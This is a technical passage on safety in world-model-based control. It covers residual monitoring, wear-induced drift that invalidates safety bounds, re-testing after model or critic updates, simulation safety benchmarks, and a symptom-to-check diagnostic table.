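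A large residual may come from a model error, a sensor fault or a change in the environment, and the residual alone does not show which. The model can also be wrong when the residual is small. With the worn motor, the prediction error is 0.65 times the deviation, so at a deviation of 0.01 it is 0.0065, which gusts of typical size 0.1 would hide. The wear becomes obvious only when a large disturbance requires strong control, so the engineer should test the motor deliberately at intervals.

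### Drift and updates

Wear can invalidate a safety proof long before it causes a visible failure. For example, the tightened limits for the scalar system assume a total error of at most 0.1. With control limited to 1, a motor that has lost 5% of its strength can increase that error by as much as 0.05, which is enough to push the system beyond recovery. When residuals show this drift, the operator has to restrict the operating range until new data support a new bound.

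Updates can invalidate earlier results too:

| Change | What it invalidates | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Error bounds, uncertainty thresholds, safety filters | All five tests, calibration and verification |
| Critic or policy | Results that depend on which states the controller visits | All five tests and verification |
| Image encoder | The meaning of the latent state for every component that uses it | As for a new dynamics model, plus tests that it still represents hazards |
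| Reward or safety cost | Rankings of plans, and the critics | Critic training, then tests 2 to 5, with test 1 for the resulting policy |
| Sensors or software | Response times, possibly the model's inputs | Timing tests, then test 1 |

A new critic requires a new prediction test even if the model is unchanged, because the controller may now visit states where the model is less accurate.

*Towards Safe World Models* recommends keeping a fixed set of test scenarios, adding newly discovered hazards to it, and setting the pass marks before looking at the results. A new version of the controller can then run in shadow mode, where it computes actions but the old version controls the machine. This shows how often the two disagree, but not what would have happened with the new version in control. The operator also needs a tested way to restore the old model, critic, thresholds and software together.

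### What safety benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks in the survey measure behaviour in simulation. Safety-Gymnasium records reward and safety cost separately, and SafeBench records collisions and task results in dangerous driving scenarios. HABIT adds interactive pedestrians and also counts unnecessary braking. Scores from these benchmarks are not directly comparable because the benchmarks define hazards differently and may count them per run, per kilometre or per hour.

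Behaviour benchmarks usually omit the model's predictions and the plans the planner rejected, so a designer can't tell from a low score whether the model or the planner was at fault. They also rarely test whether a monitor intervenes in time, or whether the controller stays safe through a series of updates. The survey found no resource that measures the accuracy of the internal state, the ranking of alternative plans, physical harm, timely intervention and recovery from bad updates using a single definition of a hazard. A good benchmark score can help a designer choose an algorithm, but the trained controller still needs its own tests.

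### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Small error on old recordings, large error under the new policy | The policy has left the training data | Compare errors inside and outside the recorded region |
| Critic and long model rollouts agree, but the real return is lower | Wrong dynamics or reward model | Compare predicted and recorded rewards, then states |
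| Critic predicts more than long model rollouts give | Critic error | Check the flags for time limits and the critics' disagreement at the ends of rollouts |
| Estimate matches the return with the planner but not with the policy network alone | The planner and the policy network behave differently | Compare their actions in the same states |
| Low predicted safety cost, but real violations | Missing failures in the data, or a hazard missing from the safety cost | Run the recorded actions through the model and see whether it predicts the violation |
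| No violations, but frequent takeovers | Unsafe proposals or an overcautious filter | Replay the blocked actions in an independent simulator |
| No violations and little reward | The controller avoids the task | Measure task completion and distance travelled |
| Every trial passes, but deviations grow | Slow instability | Run longer trials and measure growth per step |
| A measured path leaves the verified tube | Error bound too small, or drift | Recalculate the bound from recent runs of the same policy |
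| Residuals grow over weeks | Wear | Re-estimate the strength of the control |
| Residuals jump suddenly | Sensor fault, delay or new conditions | Check sensor times and readings before retraining |
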